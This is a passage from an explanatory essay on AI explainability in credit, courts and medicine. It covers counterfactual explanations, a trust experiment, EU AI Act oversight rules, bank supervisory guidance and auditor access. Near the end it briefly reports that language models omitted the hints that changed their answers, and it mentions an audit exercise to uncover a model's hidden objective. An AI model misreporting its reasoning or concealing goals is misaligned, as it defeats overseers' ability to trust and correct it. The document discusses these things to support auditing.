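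Australia's new duty, which applies from 10 December 2026, covers more programs than the European rules but requires companies to disclose much less. It covers programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, and programs that substantially and directly inform such decisions. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). A company only has to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the programs use, which kinds of decision they make alone and which they inform. An applicant refused credit could learn from the policy that the bank's software uses her income and debts in credit decisions, but not why the bank refused her.

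The explanation an applicant is entitled to ranges from a paragraph on a website to a description of how the lender used her own data. Only the more specific explanations give her something to check. Whichever she receives, she may still want to know what to do next.

### Counterfactuals as advice

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies send people counterfactuals to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Counterfactuals reveal very little about the model, so companies can more easily provide them while protecting trade secrets. The Court came close to this proposal in the Dun & Bradstreet case when it referred to telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result.

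This kind of explanation works well for contesting a decision. An applicant who is told "With lower debt, you would have got the loan" knows that her recorded debt was decisive, so she can check that figure first. If it still includes the car loan she repaid, she has proof that the error mattered.

A counterfactual is much less reliable as advice about the future. Solon Barocas and colleagues set out the assumptions behind such advice in a 2020 paper on counterfactuals and the American lists of principal reasons. A change in the data doesn't tell a person what action to take. "Earn 800 euros more a month" leaves open whether she should ask for a raise, change jobs or work nights, and she may be able to do none of these. The search for the smallest change also doesn't account for how hard the change would be for her. Clearing 3,000 euros of debt may be the smaller change by the program's measure,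 but earning more could be easier for her if she has a promotion coming and no savings.

A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. Take an applicant with a low income and high debt but no missed payments, whose risk is 30 percent. The bank tells him that without the debt his risk would be 14 percent. He puts every spare euro towards paying it off and misses an electricity bill as a result, so his risk falls only to 20 percent. He gets the loan, but if the bank sets interest rates by risk, he will pay more interest than he expected. Other side effects, such as what a second job does to his health or his children, are never recorded in the bank's data.

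Advice can also become outdated before the applicant finishes following it. The applicant with all three problems could get below the 25 percent limit either by raising her income, which would bring her risk to 24 percent, or by clearing her debt, which would bring it to 20 percent. If she spends a year raising her income and the bank meanwhile lowers its limit to 22 percent, it will refuse her again, even though she did exactly what the letter said. If she had cleared her debt, she would have been accepted under either limit. Methods that look for the smallest sufficient change tend to give advice that is easily outdated, because the smallest change only just gets her below the limit. Retraining the model can also make the advice outdated, even if the limit stays the same.

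A bank could reduce these problems by offering several options, leaving a margin for changes in the model, and promising to honour the advice for a fixed period. The applicant could then hold the bank to its promise. But the bank would bear the cost of lending to some people its newer model would refuse, which is probably why it would prefer to give advice without a promise.

The bank also chooses which counterfactual to send the applicant. If she would have got the loan with either less debt or a different postcode, a letter that mentions only the debt is true but omits the postcode, the part most likely to interest a regulator. A change that improves her score also needn't make her a safer borrower. If she moves her debt into her husband's name, her score improves, but the household owes as much as before.

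### Explaining a lost court case

Receiving an explanation, whatever it contains, may change how people feel about a decision against them. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment by researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked (a process explanation), told another how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and gave the rest no explanation. The table shows average scores on a seven-point scale.

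| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

The press release's title overstates the result a little. With an explanation, people's cognitive trust was just above the middle of the scale and their affective trust was below it. They were still more inclined to appeal than not. But a rise of 1.4 points is large for a few sentences of text.

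The researchers think that explanations work by making people feel fairly treated. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. If they are right, the fall in appeals is good news. People who lose in court often want to know that somebody considered their case, and an explanation shows them that the court thinks they deserve reasons. Someone who understands why she lost may also avoid paying for a hopeless appeal.

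A more worrying interpretation is that explanations discourage people from challenging decisions they should challenge. The AI in the imagined case was no more reliable when the court explained it, yet people trusted it more. Under the test Jacovi and colleagues propose, that trust would be warranted only if it fell when the AI got worse. The press release describes no version of the case in which the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether this would happen. A court, bank or platform could reduce complaints with a well-written explanation without making fewer mistakes.

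The effect of general explanations favours this second reading. An account of how an AI works in general can't show someone whether it made a mistake about her, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an account of how the AI reached its recommendation. If people were using explanations to judge their own case, the specific account should have had a clearly different effect. Still, a general account could reasonably reassure people who had assumed that the court was using something like a chatbot. And because the case was imaginary, participants had no facts of their own to compare with the explanation. A real litigant might read that the AI relied on a letter she never sent, and decide to appeal.

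### A test that separates the two readings

The number of appeals can't show which of these readings is right. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and that without an explanation, half of the wrongly refused and half of the rightly refused would appeal. The invented figures below compare two explanations that each reduce the number of appeals from 500 to 350.

| | Appeals from the 200 wrongly refused | Appeals from the 800 rightly refused | All appeals |
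|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Explanation that helps people judge | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 70 | 280 | 350 |

Compared with giving no explanation, the first explanation leads to the discovery of 50 more wrong refusals, and the second to 30 fewer. Yet the bank would be equally pleased with either, and they might well get the same score on a trust questionnaire.

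An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would give each participant a file about herself, with payslips, bank statements and a refusal, and plant an error in half of the refusals, such as a debt that the statements show she has repaid. One group would get no explanation, another would get the specific reasons, and a third would get a polite letter that thanks them for their patience but contains no information about the decision. If the polite letter discourages appeals as much as the reasons do, courtesy rather than information explains the effect. Participants should also have to pay a small part of their fee to appeal, and get it back with a bonus if they are right, because otherwise they could say they would appeal without risking anything.

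A bank could run a version of this with real customers by randomly varying its refusal letters. It would then have to review a random sample of all its refusals, including those nobody contested. Otherwise it would learn only about the mistakes people complained about, and if a letter discouraged wrongly refused customers from complaining, the model would seem to have improved.

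## What do regulators and auditors need besides explanations?

A bank supervisor has to judge whether a lending model works well enough for every kind of applicant, and whether it will still work next year. Even many accurate explanations of individual decisions would not settle this, because each would show why the model gave a score but not whether the score was right.

### Evidence about the whole system

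Suppose a bank lends to 4,000 salaried people and 1,000 self-employed people, and its model predicts an average default risk of 15 percent for each group. Later, 600 of the salaried borrowers and 90 of the self-employed borrowers default. The overall default rate is 13.8 percent, close enough to the prediction to raise no concern. But while the model was right about the salaried borrowers, it greatly overestimated the risk for the self-employed, whose actual default rate was 9 percent.

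If the model overstates risk by the same proportion for people the bank refuses, a self-employed applicant with a true risk of 18 percent is scored at 30 percent and refused a loan. Her explanation may accurately list low income and high debt, but only error rates by group reveal the fault. Explanations become useful afterwards, when an engineer averages the feature scores of self-employed applicants and finds, say, that the model raises the risk score when payslips are missing.

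Tests on new data show whether the model works on people it was not trained on, including later applicants. An explanation can suggest which data to test, such as a new branch's customers if the model relies on the branch code, but it can't predict the result.

Documentation should record what the model is for, what data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. An explanation of one loan refusal won't reveal that the bank built the model for car loans and now uses it for mortgages. But explanations can help check the documentation. If the model is documented as ignoring postcodes, and an explanation method that scores unused inputs at zero gives the postcode a large score, either the documentation or the explanation is wrong.

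A log showing that loan officers overruled 4 percent of a model's recommendations doesn't show whether they corrected its errors or rejected its right answers. To find out, the bank has to mix old applications with known outcomes in with the new ones. If the model gets 50 of these old applications wrong and the officers overrule 10 of those 50, they catch a fifth of the errors. A log can also record which explanation was on the screen, but this doesn't prove that anyone read it.

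### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires much of this evidence for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't prescribe any explanation tool. The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe features that help explain the output, but only where applicable. A good test report would therefore provide much of the information Article 13 requires.

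Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. According to National Law Review, this oversight has to be substantive, and a system may count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, so a bank can't escape these duties by having an officer sign every refusal.

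Awareness is a weak requirement, however. In Ventura's experiment, people who learned exactly how an AI could go wrong were hardly better at judging it. A supplier could put a warning about automation bias on the login screen and claim to have dealt with the problem, even if officers caught no more errors than before. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

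### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that call for such oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by promising that a person will check it. When the algorithm fails, that person is blamed instead of the officials who chose it and the company that sold it.

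Human oversight policies rely on people to tell an AI system's right answers from its wrong ones, and some skill at this may not be enough. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital system, DocBot, that is right in 90 percent of cases, while doctors are right in 80 percent. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, and a doctor overrules 40 percent of DocBot's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. She is clearly better than chance at telling them apart, but she corrects 40 errors and introduces 90.

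If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, overseers improve on its accuracy only if

(share of wrong answers overruled) / (share of right answers overruled) > a / (1 − a)

For DocBot, the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If DocBot were right 98 percent of the time, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely.

In one of Senoner's two experiments, factory workers with heat maps had a ratio of about 69, above the 39 they needed. In the other, radiologists had a ratio of just under 3, below the 9 they needed, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted every AI answer. Each ratio depends on only five AI errors, though, and a hospital may accept extra false alarms if they help it find one more tumour.

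According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human makes it safer. Patients may trust DocBot more because a doctor signs its diagnoses, even if she cannot explain or change them. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, that extra trust is unwarranted.

There is still a good case for keeping people involved. A loan officer may know something that isn't in the data, such as that the applicant's employer closed last week. He can also listen to objections and raise the alarm if the system starts refusing everyone. Green doesn't propose leaving algorithms to run alone either. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and to submit that justification for public review. In-Mind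 recommends that organisations first define the overseer's purpose, such as finding errors or hearing complaints, and treat oversight as one of several safeguards.

A bank could use the planted applications to meet that burden of proof. If its officers fall short of the required ratio overall but do well when they find a factual mistake in the file, the bank could let them correct the facts and rerun the model. It could send their other disagreements with the model to a second reviewer. A bank without any figures has no grounds for telling a supervisor that human review makes up for the model's faults.

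### How bank supervisors treat models they can't explain

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, reviews rules on financial models from five countries. Few of the rules mention explainability, but most imply it, since they expect independent reviewers to judge whether a model's design is sound. The rules also demand the closest scrutiny of complex models in risky uses, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it, as the paper points out.

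The paper proposes exceptions to the standard for explainability. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing them in various scenarios. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" and falls only a little short of the standard, a supervisor could allow it with safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether its outputs stay consistent, some run by outsiders, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

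For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests a stricter output floor, which is a minimum that applies even if the bank's own model gives a lower figure. The Basel III rules already set this floor at 72.5 percent of the amount a standard method requires. In a simplified example, if the standard method requires 100 million euros and the bank's model only 50 million, the bank must hold 72.5 million. With a floor of 85 percent, it would have to hold 85 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to understand it.

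US regulators have also moved towards judging models by their results. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance recommends testing a model on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it throughout its use. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and senior enough to get the model changed. To check a model's design, a bank may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others, whichever is more practical.

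One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its older handbook on model risk at the same time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook for its requirement that banks decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its use. The new guidance isn't binding, and a bank won't face criticism just for ignoring it.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which doesn't cover everything that matters to an applicant. Comparing predictions with outcomes also leaves out the people the bank refused. A model that refuses too many reliable self-employed applicants costs the bank a little profit and could pass every such test. American law on lending discrimination applies separately, but it doesn't list self-employment as a protected characteristic.

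The April guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published in November under the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, gives examiners a separate framework for these systems. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

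Explainability is one of several factors in the supervisory framework for AI from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which creates no new duties for banks. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that examiners can rate a system by whether its output can be traced to a rationale good enough for the refusal letters that American lenders must send. Real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four risk tiers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), one round of testing may not be enough, because a vendor's update or a changed prompt can alter what the system does. Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

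National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. For a language model, that means recording the documents it received, the version that was running and each step it took. An examiner can rely on such a record more than on the model's own account of its reasons, because models often left out the hints that had changed their answers.

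Supervisors are still developing explanation tools. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) describes a project in which the Bank for International Settlements and the Hong Kong and UK authorities are building prototype explanation tools for financial supervision.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

A model that has passed every test may not also need to be explained. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine has never required explanations of treatments that are shown to work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Evidence that the drugs worked justified their use. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory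 can still do harm. In 1989, for example, a trial found that drugs used to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were killing patients. London wants developers to prove a model's accuracy on a well-defined task, and hospitals to use it only for that task.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), based on the weaknesses of explanation tools. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, doctors can't tell what about that part affected the network's output, and they are likely to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi's team recommends thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead of explanations for individual patients. They think explanations can still help developers and auditors study a model's overall behaviour.

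Bank regulators have faced the same problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors on the rule that a capital model's results be "plausible and intuitive". AI estimates sometimes look odd but prove more accurate than those of traditional models. A supervisor who insisted on intuitive results would reject some good models and approve some bad ones.

The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a model's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner. DeGrave's COVID networks failed this way in Spain, and accuracy figures alone didn't show which image features they were using. Drugs also have to improve patients' health in trials, and Ud Din's review of explanations for medical images found almost no studies that measured whether patients' health improved. Few medical AI systems would meet London's standard if regulators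 applied it as strictly as they do to drugs.

People who insist on explanations also point out that a model's average accuracy doesn't help an individual contest a decision. If a bank tells a wrongly refused applicant that its model is right 97 percent of the time, she has nothing to argue with. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right on the grounds that people need to understand the rules that govern decisions about them to speak up for themselves. Testing can't provide that understanding, although the applicant may need only the data and the rule that decided her case, as with the recorded car loan.

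Explanations can also help assign responsibility. A wrongly refused loan may be the fault of the clerk who entered a repaid debt as unpaid, the engineers who trained the model on poor data, or the manager who used the model for a kind of loan it was never tested on. If a faithful explanation shows that the refusal was based on the debt, investigators can trace the error to the clerk's entry. An unfaithful explanation may lead them to blame the wrong person, which is worse than having no explanation. To find out whether the manager was at fault, they need the model's documentation and test results.

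The hardest case for London's side is a model that is used outside the conditions it was tested in without anyone noticing. Suppose the bank launches an app in which applicants type in their own income. Some of them exaggerate, but the resulting defaults may take years to appear. By monitoring the inputs, the bank could notice within a week that reported incomes had jumped. An explanation method that shows how heavily the model relies on income would help the bank decide whether to suspend the model. So explanations are useful for monitoring, but here again they help the bank choose what to investigate, and it still has to measure the effect.

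London and Ghassemi have the better argument when someone is deciding whether to approve a model, provided that the model is tested in conditions like those in which people will use it. Their argument is a much weaker reason to give the refused applicant no explanation.

### What an auditor needs to see

An outside auditor who wants to run these tests may be allowed only to send the model inputs and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. Suppose a loan model has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and a fault makes it refuse anyone with one particular combination of 20 answers. An auditor who tries a million of the more than a billion possible applicants at random has a 39 percent chance of never triggering the fault. If the model is a set of rules, someone who can read them may find the fault in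 an afternoon.

Nobody can read a large neural network like that, but access to its internals, which Casper and colleagues call white-box access, still helps. An auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. She can also examine its activations, or train it a little further to see whether harmful abilities that seemed to be gone come back easily. In Anthropic's exercise, which asked teams to find a model's hidden objective, only the teams that had the weights and training data succeeded.

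Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests. This makes many faults much easier to find. For example, an auditor could discover that a COVID network's positive and negative images came from different places without having to query the network.

A company's own explanations are a poor substitute for any of this. Explanation tools disagree, so a bank that wants to look good can pick the one with the most reassuring output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research showing that people can deliberately construct misleading but plausible explanations of a black box. Auditors should therefore run the tools themselves, on cases they choose.

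Companies object that full access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises or run white-box tests through a restricted connection that prevents them from copying the weights, with legal penalties for leaks. Under the AI Act, authorities can get the documentation and the training and test data for a high-risk system, but they can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

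Often the bank has no access either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had built it. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still considers it sound practice for banks to understand a vendor model's design and check its results. Japan's regulator allows banks to validate such models with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter, and treats a vendor's model that a bank doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. Taken literally, that would rule out every large language model. A bank that can't examine a model itself could instead require the vendor, by contract, to give an independent auditor access.
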